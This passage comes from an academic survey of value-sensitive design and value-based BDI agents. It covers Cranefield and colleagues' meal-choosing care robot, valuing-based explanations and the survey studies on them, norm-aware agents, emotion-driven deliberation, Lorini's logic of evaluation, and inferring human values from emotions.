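If designers cannot simply accept what stakeholders want, someone must have the authority to overrule the stakeholders. Van de Poel proposes that the people involved examine the values together, rather than giving this authority to designers or their clients. He warns that a negotiated compromise may favour the powerful and neglect marginalised people or future generations. Views can also differ sharply. In *AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, Yoo, Rodriguez and Shi (2025) invited 17 people who had experienced depression to try a chatbot and identified five values: informational support, emotional support, personalisation, privacy and crisis management. The participants' excitement contrasted with the concerns of earlier researchers. VSD can reveal such a disagreement, but it has no rule for deciding whose view should prevail. A partial answer is that people can agree on requirements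 without agreeing on the reasons for them. For example, staff may want a sign on the bedroom door to prevent complaints, while residents may want it for their privacy.

Critics also dispute whether any values are universal. Friedman and colleagues say that some are, although cultures express them differently. For example, Inuit families in igloos have conventions that protect privacy without separate rooms. Other researchers argue that a list drawn up in advance can hide what matters to people in a particular place, and that designers should start from those people's experience. Umbrello and van de Poel see weaknesses in both approaches, since a list can omit a value and stakeholders can fail to mention one. The OpenClaw study gives the critics some support. The nine values that Ma and colleagues added, including dependability and affordability, accounted for 60% of the posts. But Friedman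 and colleagues never claimed that their list was complete, and they limited it to values with ethical import, which may exclude affordability.

Another objection is that how people use a technology, rather than how it is designed, determines which values it serves. Staff could ignore the camera's alerts or watch the videos for amusement. Van de Poel accepts that design alone does not determine which values are served, but points out that it does determine what users can do. If the system produces no bathroom video, for example, staff cannot watch one.

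There is little evidence that VSD improves outcomes. Van de Poel finds few good examples of projects that addressed several values from start to finish and then evaluated the results systematically. He adds that there are no good methods for checking whether a finished design embodies the intended values. Spiekermann and Winkler report that various case studies have tested value-based engineering, but their earlier article, *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020), lists measuring how ethical a system is as an open challenge. In the care-home study, Bayen and colleagues timed how long residents lay on the floor but had no comparable outcome measure for privacy. To test VSD itself, researchers would have to measure both time on the floor and privacy, and compare the camera with one designed without VSD.

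## How values choose among an agent's plans

Value hierarchies normally appear only in design documents, but in 2017 Cranefield and colleagues built one into a running BDI agent, where it determines which plans the agent carries out. Their example is a care robot that has to give an elderly person a meal. It can serve toast, a frozen meal, or a pizza from one of two companies. One is local and within walking distance, and the other is a multinational that is cheaper but less sustainable. The robot considers four values: the user's desires, health, wealth and sustainability.

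### The goal-plan tree

A *goal-plan tree* shows the ways an agent can achieve a goal. Each goal branches into alternative plans, of which the agent needs only one, and each plan branches into sub-goals that the agent must all achieve in order. The robot's main goal is that the user eats. Its only plan has three sub-goals: choose a meal, prepare it and consume it.

The designer annotates each plan with its *effects*, the amounts by which it raises or lowers each value. Choosing a pizza adds 20 to desire, for example, and eating it takes 5 from health. Some effects depend on circumstances. Walking to the local pizza company adds 4 to health and 10 to sustainability, but requires good weather. Driving there adds 7 to sustainability and nothing to health. Good and bad weather are equally likely in the model, so the program averages the two cases. The effects of each meal add up as follows.

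| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 |
| Local pizza | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 |
| Multinational's pizza | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 |

### Targets, levels, decay and salience

Four more quantities determine how much these effects matter:

- The *target* *T*(*v*) is how much of value *v* the agent aims for. It stays constant.
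- The *level* *S*(*v*) is how well the value is satisfied at the moment. Cranefield and colleagues call it the "Value State".
- *Decay* is the fall in the level over time if nothing promotes the value. Someone who has had no coffee for a long time, for instance, has a low level of hedonism. The designer chooses how fast levels decay.
- The *salience* sal(*v*, *g*) is how relevant the value is to the current goal *g*.

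The agent looks for the combination of plans that minimises

Σ<sub>*v*</sub> sal(*v*, *g*) × (max{*T*(*v*) − *S*(*v*), 0})²

where *S*(*v*) is the level after the plans' effects. In words, it takes each value's shortfall from its target, squares it, multiplies it by the salience and adds up the results. A value at or above its target contributes nothing. Squaring gives priority to the values that are furthest behind. If the targets are 100, raising sustainability from 20 to 30 reduces its squared shortfall by 1,500 (from 6,400 to 4,900), while raising wealth from 80 to 90 reduces it by only 300 (from 400 to 100).

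The agent's priorities therefore change with the situation, even though its targets stay the same. It can favour health on most days and pleasure when the user has gone without it for long enough, whereas an agent with a fixed ranking of values would always put the same one first.

### What the solver does

The robot cannot simply pick the best plan for each sub-goal separately, because the choices depend on one another. If it chooses pizza, it also has to fetch a pizza, and the user has to eat it. Cranefield and colleagues therefore translate the tree into constraints and give them to a constraint solver, a general-purpose program that finds the best solution satisfying a set of conditions. The main constraints are these:

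1. The agent selects exactly one plan for each goal.
2. A goal has the effects of the selected plan, and that plan's conditions must hold.
3. A plan's effects are the sum of the effects of its sub-goals, unless the designer has annotated the plan directly.
4. Choices must match, so a robot that has chosen the local company cannot order from the multinational.

The solver returns the best path through the tree. The agent then pursues its goal in the usual way, except that each plan has an extra condition that lets it run only if it is on that path. If the path includes a walk or a drive, the agent runs the solver again once it knows the weather.

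This works with unmodified Jason, a standard BDI programming language. However, the translation takes place before the program runs, so the agent cannot acquire new plans later. The meal problem has 194 variables and 370 constraints, and the solver took an average of 0.23 seconds over ten runs on a laptop-class processor.

### Which meal should the robot serve?

In the main test, all four values have equal salience and a target of 100. The current levels are 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. Cranefield and colleagues report that the solver chose the local pizza. Applying the formula by hand to the published effects gives a different answer.

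| Meal | Levels afterwards (desire, health, wealth, sustainability) | Squared shortfalls (health, wealth, sustainability) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | 120, 60, 73, 35 | 1,600 + 729 + 4,225 | 6,554 |
| Toast | 115, 40, 79, 40 | 3,600 + 441 + 3,600 | 7,641 |
| Local pizza | 130, 47, 60, 28.5 | 2,809 + 1,600 + 5,112.25 | 9,521.25 |
| Multinational's pizza | 130, 45, 70, 15 | 3,025 + 900 + 7,225 | 11,150 |

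The robot should serve the frozen meal, which has the lowest total. Changing the saliences would not put the local pizza ahead, because the frozen meal is better for three of the four values. The fourth, desire, adds nothing to either total, since it is above its target whatever the user eats.

Cranefield and colleagues also describe three other situations. They correctly report that the frozen meal wins when all four values are equally important. With every level at 50, for example, the frozen meal has the lowest score, 7,674, and toast comes second with 9,126. They are also right that toast wins when wealth overrides everything else, since toast is the cheapest option.

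The remaining case, in which wealth is somewhat more important than the other values and sustainability does not matter, is less clear. According to the paper, the multinational's pizza wins because of its "cost saving". It is cheaper than the local pizza, but the frozen meal is both cheaper and healthier, so only the user's desire for pizza could put the multinational's pizza ahead of the frozen meal.

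Pizza can win under the formula if desire has decayed far enough. If desire has fallen to 60 and the other three values are at their targets, the multinational's pizza wins with a score of 550, against 809 for the local pizza and 949 for the frozen meal. If the user also has money to spare, with wealth at 120, the local pizza wins with 409 against the multinational's 450.

### Explaining choices with valuings

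A user who expected pizza may want to know why a frozen meal arrived. Cranefield and colleagues left such explanations to future work. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues give a method for generating them, based on the psychologist Bertram Malle's research into how people explain their own behaviour. Malle found that people give three kinds of reasons: beliefs, desires and *valuings*, which express a positive or negative attitude to an action or its outcome, as in "I like snow".

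In the example, Jo, an academic visiting a colleague called Ann, wants coffee. The kitchen has bad free coffee, but the machine needs a staff card. Ann's office has good free coffee, but only when she is there. A shop a few buildings away has very good coffee, but Jo has to pay for it. The agent's goal-plan tree contains the three options, each with a condition and annotations for quality, cost and distance.

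To explain why it chose one option, the agent collects:

- the condition that made the chosen option possible;
- the conditions that failed and so ruled out other options;
- a valuing that compares the chosen option with any others that were possible.

If Ann is out, the explanation for going to the shop is that Jo had money, Ann was not in her office, and Jo prefers the shop's coffee to the kitchen's. The agent can add the desire it was pursuing, any option it tried without success, and "links" between actions, such as paying in order to get the coffee. The time needed to produce an explanation grows only in proportion to the size of the tree.

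A valuing can still leave out something important. In one of the generated examples, quality and price matter equally, and distance matters less. The agent explains that it chose the shop for its better coffee and shorter distance, but does not mention that the shop is the most expensive option.

### Do people want valuings in an explanation?

Winikoff and colleagues first tested the coffee example in an online survey of 109 people. Each participant learned which coffee Jo had chosen and ranked five explanations. The two that people generally ranked highest both included valuings. One combined a valuing with a belief ("This is the best possible coffee available; I had no money"), and the other made a specific comparison ("This coffee is better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop"). Explanations that gave only beliefs, or beliefs and a goal, generally ranked lower. The explanation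 that gave only a valuing, that this was the best coffee available, came last in two of the three groups. It did better in the group where Jo had gone to the shop, which really did have the best coffee.

*Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) reports a second survey, with 74 respondents, about an assistant much like Ana's. In the survey's scenario, a phone assistant called SAM has bought its user a bus ticket home, although the user normally walks or cycles. Respondents ranked five explanations made from different combinations of four components. The researchers then estimated how each component changed the odds that people would prefer an explanation.

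| Component | Example | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Valuing | The bus is quickest, and SAM believes that speed matters most to the user | +1,002.3% |
| Belief | No bicycle was available | +127% |
| Desire | SAM wanted to let the user catch the bus | +71.6% |
| Link | The user needed a ticket to take the bus | −68.65% |

A valuing therefore multiplied the odds by about eleven. The most popular explanation combined valuings and beliefs, and people preferred it to a shorter one with only valuings. The result for links is less certain, because only one of the five explanations contained a link, and it was also the longest.

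Both surveys compared explanations with each other. In *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, Winikoff (2026) also asked whether an explanation is better than none. Participants read about a search-and-rescue drone and a robot that makes pancakes, with three scenarios for each. One group received full explanations, another received none, and a third received contrastive explanations, which explain only why the agent did one thing instead of another. For example, a full explanation of why an agent fetched its own staff card contains six reasons. A contrastive explanation of why it did not borrow a colleague's card instead contains only two: it had its own card and preferred to use it.

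After excluding unreliable responses, Winikoff analysed 104 of the 161 received. Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones for both systems, but neither type produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who received full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received none. Winikoff suggests that long or complex explanations may reduce confidence. A contrastive explanation may also fail if it addresses the wrong alternative. In one scenario, the explanation covered why the robot had not tossed the pancake, which participants may never have expected it to do.

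These findings are consistent with the earlier preference for valuings, since people may prefer one explanation to another even if neither increases their trust. Lower confidence could be useful if an explanation revealed a bad decision, but Winikoff considered the systems in this study trustworthy.

### Adding norms

An agent's plans may also be subject to norms. Some normative BDI agents keep beliefs, desires, intentions and norms in separate components, with rules that pass conclusions between them. Researchers have extended these agents to represent values explicitly, including whether a condition promotes or demotes each one. The agent can then take account of its user's values as well as society's rules.

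Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, instead turn each norm into a small goal-plan tree. Their example is a commuter who can walk, drive, share a ride or use public transport, where passengers must have a ticket or pay a fine. The method has four steps:

1. Turn the norm into a goal with three plans: travel without a ticket, buy a ticket, or do nothing because the norm does not apply.
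2. Link this goal to the public transport plan at a point where the agent can still buy a ticket.
3. Annotate the plans with valuings. Here the term means properties of an option, such as its speed and cost.
4. When the agent has to choose, compare the valuings and select a plan to which it prefers no other.

The agent also includes the costs of obeying or breaking the norm when it evaluates public transport as a whole. It can therefore respond to the norm by buying a ticket, knowingly travelling without one, or choosing another way to get to work.

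In the example, a ticket costs 1 and the expected fine, which accounts for the chance of not getting caught, is 1.5. The agent multiplies the ticket price by a factor that reflects how much it values spending on public services. It buys the ticket if the factor is below 1.5 and risks the fine if the factor is higher. With a factor of 2, for example, the ticket counts as 2, so the agent risks the fine. An agent that values sustainability may still drive if driving costs less than both the adjusted ticket price and the expected fine. Sustainability makes public transport count as one step faster, which only makes it equal to the car in speed, so the agent then chooses by cost.

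The annotations for travelling without a ticket also include "reputation loss", but the preference rules in the example compare only speed, sustainability and cost. Because an annotation has no effect unless a rule uses it, the agent decides whether to dodge the fare without considering its reputation.

### Who sets the numbers?

In the meal example, the designer supplies the effects, targets, saliences and rate of decay. Cranefield and colleagues do not explain how to obtain them from the user. A value of +20 for the desire for pizza suits someone who loves pizza, but another user might need a negative number. A designer could instead use a system that learns the weights from people's choices.

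The units also affect the result. Whether a pizza lowers wealth by 20 points or 40 is an arbitrary choice. Doubling every number for wealth, including its target and current level, would leave the user's finances unchanged but quadruple the squared shortfall, which has the same effect as making wealth four times as salient.

Winikoff and colleagues' norm-aware agent avoids some of these difficulties because it needs only a preference relation without cycles, which may leave some pairs of options unranked. If several options are equally good or incomparable, the agent may choose any of them. A designer can therefore say that an agent prefers buying a ticket to risking a fine without saying by how much. But their example still uses numbers for costs, and someone has to decide that sustainability is worth one step of speed.

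Explanations can help users find mistakes in these settings. SAM's explanation includes its belief that speed matters most to the user. A user who prefers exercise can see that this belief is wrong, but could not tell why SAM bought the ticket from the purchase alone. Morgan and Wyner warn that some papers blur the terminology by using "valuing" to mean a preference. "The bus is fast" describes an option, while "I prefer the bus" includes a judgement about how much speed matters.

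### Can one value make up for another?

The formula allows a gain in one value to compensate for a loss in another. In the main meal example, the robot serves toast instead of the frozen meal once wealth is about 4.8 times as salient as each other value. This saves six points of wealth but lowers health from 50 to 40, whereas the frozen meal would have raised it to 60. The formula sets no minimum level for health, so a designer who wanted to rule out a harmful meal completely would have to add a condition to the plan for that meal.

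Compensation has a limit in the other direction, because a surplus does not affect the choice. When desire is already at 110, pizza's extra 20 points cannot offset even a small loss of health, so the robot ignores how much the user wants pizza.

Whether two values conflict may depend on the options. *On Conforming and Conflicting Values* (Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues, 2019) says that two values *conflict* for an action in a given state if the action raises the level of one and lowers the level of the other, and *conform* if it raises both or lowers both. Someone who values frugality and quality faces a conflict when choosing between a flimsy table for $100 and a sturdy one for $200. If the shop halves the price of the sturdy table, buying it serves both values.

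By this definition, wealth and sustainability conflict when the robot serves toast, which slightly lowers one and raises the other. They conform when it orders from the multinational, which lowers both. Chhogyal and colleagues call two values *inherently conflicting* if they conflict whenever an action affects either of them, as with support for a free market and support for a regulated one. They call a set of values inconsistent if it contains such a pair. Because these definitions use only the direction of each change, an agent can use them to identify a trade-off but not to decide whether it is worth making.

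Cranefield and colleagues place a stricter requirement on designers. Following Schwartz, they say that opposing values cannot both be important at the same time. The formula does not enforce this, so the designer has to choose numbers that meet the requirement. Morgan and Wyner mention two more recent systems that use all ten of Schwartz's values and adjust each value's effect according to which related values are present.

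### The lack of larger tests

The solver's time of 0.23 seconds comes from a single small problem. The number of possible paths grows quickly as choices are added, and ten independent choices with three plans each give 59,049 combinations. A solver does not need to check every combination, but Cranefield and colleagues give no measurements for larger trees and list scalability as future work. The norm-aware agent has run only on the commuting example and variations of it. Winikoff and colleagues suggest simulating people's behaviour during the COVID pandemic as a larger test, which would also show how much time the extra reasoning takes.

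Winikoff generated 1,000 random goal-plan trees and compared the lengths of full and contrastive explanations for their actions. Once full explanations contained more than about ten reasons, the median length of the contrastive ones stayed roughly constant. An agent with a large tree could therefore still give a short answer if it knew which alternative the user had in mind.

All three studies with people used written scenarios about imagined agents. No participant lived with a robot that chose their meals, so the studies could not measure whether a robot's choices would match participants' values over weeks of use, or whether participants would correct its settings after reading an explanation.

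## Values as mental attitudes

The meal-serving robot's values are numbers that its designer attached to plans. Another approach is to treat a value as a mental attitude, a state that an agent has towards a proposition, like believing or desiring it. To build such an agent, a designer has to know how valuing differs from the other attitudes.

### Good for something and simply good

The cognitive scientists Miceli and Castelfranchi (1989), in *A cognitive approach to values*, define an evaluation as a belief that something has the power to achieve a certain goal, and a value as an evaluation that leaves out the goal. Consoli (2019) similarly describes evaluations as beliefs about "what is good for what" and why. For example, "The bus is good for saving money" is an evaluation. People who call altruism a value mean that altruism is good, but they don't specify what it is good for, and they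 may not know. Miceli and Castelfranchi call this a "cut off" evaluation.

Values are hard to refute partly because they do not mention a goal. Ana can disprove "the taxi is good for arriving on time" by taking a taxi and arriving late, but no journey could disprove "punctuality is good". The missing goal also makes values more general, since an evaluation matters only where someone has the goal it mentions, whereas "health is good" applies to food, transport and housing. It also makes values similar to norms. "Exercise is good for losing weight" is advice for people who want to lose weight, but "exercise is good" sounds like advice for everyone, which is why Miceli and Castelfranchi relate values to absolute imperatives.

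Values can also generate goals. Because a value is a kind of evaluation, an agent can use it to judge things it has never encountered. If a cycle path opens near Ana's home, an assistant that values her health could judge the path good and adopt the goal of getting her to try it. A desire to be at the dentist's by ten would not lead to that goal.

A value is therefore a belief that works partly like a goal. *The role of evaluation in cognition and social interaction* (Miceli and Castelfranchi, 2000) adds that values are terminal, meaning that people pursue them for their own sake. *Desires, goals, intentions, and values* (Miceli and Castelfranchi, 2002) lists values among the mental representations that motivate an agent.

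A judgement might lose its goal because means often become ends, as Castelfranchi (2016) observes in *In search of a principled theory of the ‘value’ of knowledge*. Money is useful for so many things that people come to want it for itself. Similarly, Ana may have begun saving to afford something, and still think thrift is good long after she has forgotten what it was. Castelfranchi also distinguishes two ways a goal can matter to someone. People can calculate its importance from the other goals it would serve or frustrate, and can then give their reasons. Or they can simply feel its importance, as they often do when a moral value is involved, and may then have no reasons to give.

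Under this definition, someone who says that honesty is good because it builds trust has supplied the missing goal, so honesty should now be an ordinary evaluation for them rather than a value. Yet people who can defend a value do not seem to hold it any less. One possible reply is that most people who defend honesty this way would still think it good even if it did not build trust.

### A state of mind or a set of dispositions?

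If a value is a kind of belief, a person could hold one without acting on it. *Do you believe in Deep Down?* (Jahn and Beck, 2023) describes Barak, who for years works through tensions with his partner Abby, shares her ups and downs, and gives weight to her needs when he makes decisions. Then he becomes severely depressed and does almost none of this, although he still sincerely says that he values the relationship.

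On what Jahn and Beck call the *surface-account*, Barak no longer values it, because to value something is to have enough of the characteristic dispositions, which concern how one acts, feels and deliberates. On the *layer-account*, he may still value it, because to value something is to have a mental state that represents it as valuable. This state normally causes the dispositions, so they are evidence that it exists, but Barak's sincere statement is evidence too.

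Miceli and Castelfranchi's definition is most naturally read as a layer-account, since it identifies a value with a belief. Philosophers have proposed other accounts of the mental state involved in valuing. Michael Smith holds that valuing something is believing that one has a normative reason to pursue it. Gary Watson ties valuing closely to judging something good. David Lewis holds that valuing something is desiring to desire it, which separates values from ordinary desires. For example, a smoker who is trying to quit desires a cigarette but does not desire to desire it.

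Samuel Scheffler objects that theories of this kind leave out emotional vulnerability. On his view, valuing something involves at least four elements:

- believing that it is good or worthwhile;
- being susceptible to various emotions about it;
- being disposed to experience those emotions as appropriate;
- being disposed to treat facts about it as reasons for action.

Jahn and Beck reply that a layer-account can accept all the dispositions on this list as normal effects of valuing. They also point out that Scheffler says only that valuing "involves" these elements, so his view is compatible with either account.

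Jahn and Beck leave the choice between the accounts open, and expect it to depend on what people want to use the concept for. The layer-account could give deeper explanations, because it places the cause of behaviour inside the person. The surface-account is a better guide to what the person will do. It also encourages self-examination, since people can't establish that they value something just by saying so.

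The choice of account also affects which programs count as having values. On a layer-account, a program needs something inside it that represents privacy as valuable, so a care-home camera that merely lacks a microphone does not value privacy. On a surface-account, valuing depends on what the program does. The camera reliably protects private conversations, but it has none of the emotional or deliberative dispositions, so it probably does not value privacy on this account either. Conversely, the fare-dodging agent stores an annotation for "reputation loss" but never uses it, and on a surface-account storing it is not enough to make the agent value its reputation.

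### An agent that expects to feel pride or self-reproach

The agents described so far can choose according to a value, but they do not react when somebody violates it. Battaglino, Damiano and Lesmo (2013), in *Emotional Range in Value-sensitive Deliberation*, design a BDI agent that does. They intend it for virtual companions and characters in interactive stories, which need to show believable emotions. They classify emotions following the psychologists Ortony, Clore and Collins, who distinguish reactions to events, such as joy, from reactions to actions, such as pride.

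For each value, the agent stores its importance *r*, the degree *d* to which society shares it, and a set of violation conditions. Both *r* and *d* range from −1 to 1. A value is *at stake* when the agent believes that one of its violation conditions holds. Honesty, for example, is at stake when the agent believes that someone has stolen something. The agent has individual goals, such as eating chocolate, and moral goals, each of which is to re-establish a value that is at stake.

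1. The agent perceives its surroundings and updates its beliefs.
2. It checks the violation conditions and lists the values at stake.
3. It adopts the individual goals whose conditions now hold, and may adopt moral goals for the values at stake.
4. It works out plans for these goals in outline, and predicts which goals and values each plan would serve or threaten.
5. It predicts how much joy, distress, pride and self-reproach each plan would bring, and combines these into a score.
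6. It commits itself to the plan with the highest score and starts to carry it out.
7. It observes what has changed and who caused it, and has the emotions that fit.

Values influence an agent when it forms goals and when it compares plans. *Evaluative Cognition* likewise treats evaluation as essential to selecting goals and adopting plans.

In step 5, joy comes from achieving individual goals and distress from making them unachievable. Pride comes from re-establishing values and self-reproach from putting them at stake. Battaglino and colleagues give a separate formula for each emotion, but all four contain the same factor, so the score of a plan π simplifies to

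*u*(π) = (*P* / *E*) × (*G*<sup>+</sup> + *V*<sup>+</sup> − *G*<sup>−</sup> − *V*<sup>−</sup>)

Here *P* is the plan's probability of success and *E* is its cost. *G*<sup>+</sup> is the total importance of the individual goals that the plan achieves, and *G*<sup>−</sup> is the total importance of those it threatens. *V*<sup>+</sup> is the total of *r* + *d* for the values that the plan re-establishes, and *V*<sup>−</sup> is the same total for those it puts at stake.

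In Battaglino and colleagues' example, Max wants a chocolate that belongs to Mary. He can steal it, which would put honesty at stake, or ask her for it, which is less likely to work. They give no numbers, so suppose that the chocolate has an importance of 0.9, both plans cost 1, theft succeeds with probability 0.9 and asking with probability 0.4. If honesty has *r* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.2, theft scores 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.18 and asking scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so Max asks. If he cares less about honesty and *r* is 0.1, theft scores 0.54 and he steals.

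The formula ranks plans wrongly when they do more harm than good. Suppose Mary is away, so Max can get the chocolate only by stealing it, and its value to him falls to 0.5. With honesty at 0.7, a competent theft with a 90% chance of success scores 0.9 × (0.5 − 0.7) = −0.18, while a clumsy one with a 10% chance scores −0.02. Max prefers the clumsy theft because the formula reduces his self-reproach along with his chance of success. The selection algorithm returns the plan with the best score even when every score is negative, so Max would attempt the theft, although Battaglino and colleagues say he will drop the goal if honesty matters more to him than chocolate. Adding an option to do nothing, with a score of zero, would prevent this.

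Because *r* and *d* are added together, social disapproval can also cancel out a personal conviction. If an agent gives a value an importance of 0.8 but society rejects it just as strongly (*d* = −0.8), the agent expects neither pride from defending the value nor self-reproach from betraying it.

After acting, the agent can have ten different emotions, depending on what has changed and who is responsible.

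| What has happened | The agent did it | Another agent did it |
|---|---|---|
| An individual goal is achieved | Joy | Joy |
| An individual goal fails | Distress | Distress |
| A value at stake is re-established | Pride | Admiration |
| A value is put at stake | Self-reproach | Reproach |
| A goal is achieved and a value re-established | Gratification | Gratitude |
| A goal fails and a value is put at stake | Remorse | Anger |

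If Max steals the chocolate and Mary then refuses to have dinner with him, he feels remorse, because he has violated honesty and lost the dinner. Mary is angry for the same two reasons.

Battaglino and colleagues hold that an action deserves praise only if the agent did it for the sake of a value, but deserves blame if it puts a value at stake, whatever the motive. Their rules for producing emotions do not fully reflect this difference, because the rules check whether a violation has ended and who ended it. An agent that stopped a robber by accident would therefore still feel proud. In their model, effort reduces the joy that an agent expects from a plan but increases the joy it feels afterwards.

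Battaglino and colleagues had not implemented the agent and left testing to future work, including a comparison of its emotions with people's. There is therefore no evidence yet that anticipating pride and self-reproach leads to better or more believable choices than comparing values directly.

### A logic of evaluation

Lorini (2021), in *A Logic of Evaluation*, leaves out emotions and studies how an agent's values and knowledge determine its preferences. Lorini's concept of evaluation differs slightly from Miceli and Castelfranchi's because the agent judges a situation by its own values rather than by any goal it may have. The logic has three main operators.

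| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *K*φ | The agent knows that φ |
| *V*φ | The agent considers φ a valuable state of affairs |
| [⪯]φ | φ is true in every world that the agent considers at least as good as this one |

A "world" is a complete way things could be. An agent knows whatever is true in all the worlds that it cannot rule out. Each of its values is a set of these worlds, namely those in which the valuable thing is true. Two definitions connect values with preferences:

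- World *v* is at least as good as world *w* if and only if *v* satisfies every value that *w* satisfies.
- A world is ideal if and only if it satisfies all the agent's values.

The agent thus computes its preferences from its values. Two worlds are incomparable if each satisfies a value that the other does not. A world is among the *best* if no other world is better. The agent can rationally aim for any of the best worlds.

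Lorini illustrates this with two robots whose charging station is behind an obstacle. Each robot values having a charged battery and not exploiting the other. A robot exploits the other if it stands by while the other removes the obstacle. A world in which a robot stands by is never ideal for that robot, because either nobody removes the obstacle and its battery stays flat, or the other robot removes it and is exploited. As long as each robot's values can all be satisfied together, each can therefore rationally choose to remove the obstacle and cannot rationally choose to leave it.

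Unlike knowledge, values satisfy almost no logical laws in this system. An agent that knows two things also knows their conjunction, but an agent can value two things without valuing both together. In Lorini's example, Mary is planning a party, and her close friends Ann and Bob have just split up. She values inviting Ann and values inviting Bob, since it would be unfair to leave either out, but she does not value inviting both, because their meeting would embarrass everyone.

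An agent can also value a combination without valuing its parts. Someone may want children to return to school with masks and social distancing, without wanting them to return regardless of precautions. Valuing each of two things also does not imply valuing that at least one of them happens. A doctor with two critically ill patients wants to save each of them, which is different from wanting to save one or the other.

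### Mary's party

The party example illustrates the definitions. Mary can invite neither friend, only Ann, only Bob, or both, so there are four worlds. The table lists the values each world satisfies, first when Mary has only the two values about invitations, and then when she also values keeping Ann and Bob from meeting.

| Whom Mary invites | With two values | With the third value added |
|---|---|---|
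| Neither | None | They do not meet |
| Only Ann | Invite Ann | Invite Ann; they do not meet |
| Only Bob | Invite Bob | Invite Bob; they do not meet |
| Both | Invite Ann; invite Bob | Invite Ann; invite Bob |

When Mary has two values, inviting both friends is ideal because it satisfies everything she values. It is also the only best world, so it is her only rational choice. Yet inviting both is not itself one of her values. As Lorini intended, the logic allows *V*φ and *V*ψ to be true while *V*(φ ∧ ψ) is false. The combination is no less attractive for this, and Mary need not think it a bad idea.

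Lorini describes Mary's values as conflicting, but the paper defines values as conflicting only if the agent cannot satisfy them together, and Mary can invite both friends. Her values conflict only when she also values the friends not meeting. Then no world is ideal. Inviting nobody is worse than inviting only one friend, but the other three worlds are incomparable because each satisfies two values and lacks a different one. All three are best worlds, so inviting both friends is still a rational choice.

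Lorini's operation for adding a value gives the same result. It removes every existing judgement that a world without the new value is at least as good as a world with it. (The paper's explanation of this step describes the removed preferences the wrong way round, but the formula is correct.) In Mary's case, it removes the three judgements that inviting both is at least as good as each alternative, and removes "both" from the ideal worlds.

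Adding a value only removes judgements, so it can turn a tie into a preference, or a preference into incomparability, but it can never reverse a preference or make incomparable worlds comparable. Only the world in which Mary invites both satisfies both of her original values, so no other world can become better than it, however many values she adds.

To get the preferences that the story suggests, Mary has to replace those values with the more specific values of inviting Ann without Bob and inviting Bob without Ann. The logic permits this because valuing a combination does not commit her to valuing its parts. If she also values that Ann and Bob do not meet, inviting both satisfies none of her three values, inviting neither satisfies one, and inviting only one of them satisfies two. Inviting both is now the worst option and inviting only one is the best, but her values do not determine which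 friend to invite.

### Utopian values

Lorini offers two versions of the logic, which differ on whether a rational agent can value something it knows to be impossible. Lorini's example is a pacifist who believes that human conflict is unavoidable. In the version with *realistic* values, an agent that knows φ to be false cannot value φ, so the pacifist gives up the value. In the other version, the pacifist may keep it as a utopian value, but it does not influence preferences.

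Suppose Mary has lost touch with Bob and knows she cannot invite him. Two possible worlds remain, one in which she invites Ann and one in which she invites nobody. If her values must be realistic, she no longer values inviting Bob, and inviting Ann is ideal. If her values may be utopian, she can still value inviting Bob. Inviting Ann is then better than inviting nobody but not ideal, because neither world satisfies all her values. She makes the same choice in both cases, but the utopian version can represent her regret that something is missing.

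This representation is crude, however, because an agent with one utopian value must have all of them. The logic identifies a value with the set of possible worlds that satisfy it, and this set is empty for every utopian value. If Mary values inviting Bob and knows that she cannot, it follows that she also values inviting Napoleon, since she knows that this is impossible too. The logic therefore cannot represent a pacifist who longs for universal peace but not for some other impossibility.

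### What the logic leaves out

The agents in Lorini's logic know every logical consequence of what they know. If an agent knows that two propositions are true in exactly the same cases and values one, it also values the other. For example, if Mary knows that Ann's dog will come to the party if and only if Ann is invited, and she values inviting Ann, she also values the dog's coming. Lorini defends this rule as a standard for an ideally rational agent rather than as a description of people.

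Lorini gives a complete set of axioms for the logic, but checking whether a formula can be true takes at least exponential time in the worst case, which would limit the logic's practical use in a program. The paper contains proofs and small examples but no implemented agent.

Values in this logic also have no weights. An agent that values both saving a life and keeping the carpet clean would find the two incomparable if it could do only one. Lorini proposes to study a variant that counts how many values each world satisfies, which would make every pair of worlds comparable but count all values equally. With Mary's original two values and the wish that her friends do not meet, three of the worlds satisfy two values each, so they would be tied instead of incomparable. Lorini leaves weights or priorities to future work, along with operations for forgetting and revising values.

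The logic also takes an agent's values as given and does not represent how the agent arrived at them. Lorini suggests that two people may share an ultimate principle, such as fairness, but hold different values because one thinks fairness means maximising the total benefit and the other thinks it means helping the worst off.

In *The psychology of ultimate values*, Rigoli (2021) offers a theory of this earlier stage. It starts from experiences that feel good or bad without any learning, such as food, pain and admiration. The brain then looks for a general rule of life that tends to produce the good experiences across many situations. In Rigoli's example, Alexander the Great considers devoting his life to conquest, philosophy or luxury.

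| Setting | Conquest | Philosophy | Luxury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Palace | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Agora (public square) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The numbers are the probabilities of a rewarding experience. If all three settings are equally common and Alexander starts with no favourite, Bayes' rule gives conquest a probability of 0.5 and the other two 0.25 each. He adopts conquest and pursues it everywhere, even in the palace, where luxury would be more rewarding. A means to good experiences has become an end, much as Castelfranchi describes. The example shows how the theory works but does not test it, since Rigoli made up the numbers.

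### Inferring values from emotions

An assistant that serves a person also needs to find out that person's values. *What Do You Care About* (Luo, Dastani and colleagues, 2023) proposes inferring them from emotions. This reverses the kind of rule that Battaglino and colleagues use. If values and events together produce emotions, an observer who sees the event and the emotion can work out the value.

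They define joy as follows. A person is joyful about an action with respect to a value if three conditions hold:

- The person believes that the value is satisfied now.
- The person believes that it was not satisfied before the action.
- The person holds this value.

Usually an observer can see the emotion and the action but not which value is involved. If a user is upset after dropping a cup of coffee, a robot can infer only that the user cares about the cup or the coffee. If the user later drops an empty cup and isn't upset, the robot can conclude that the user cared about the coffee.

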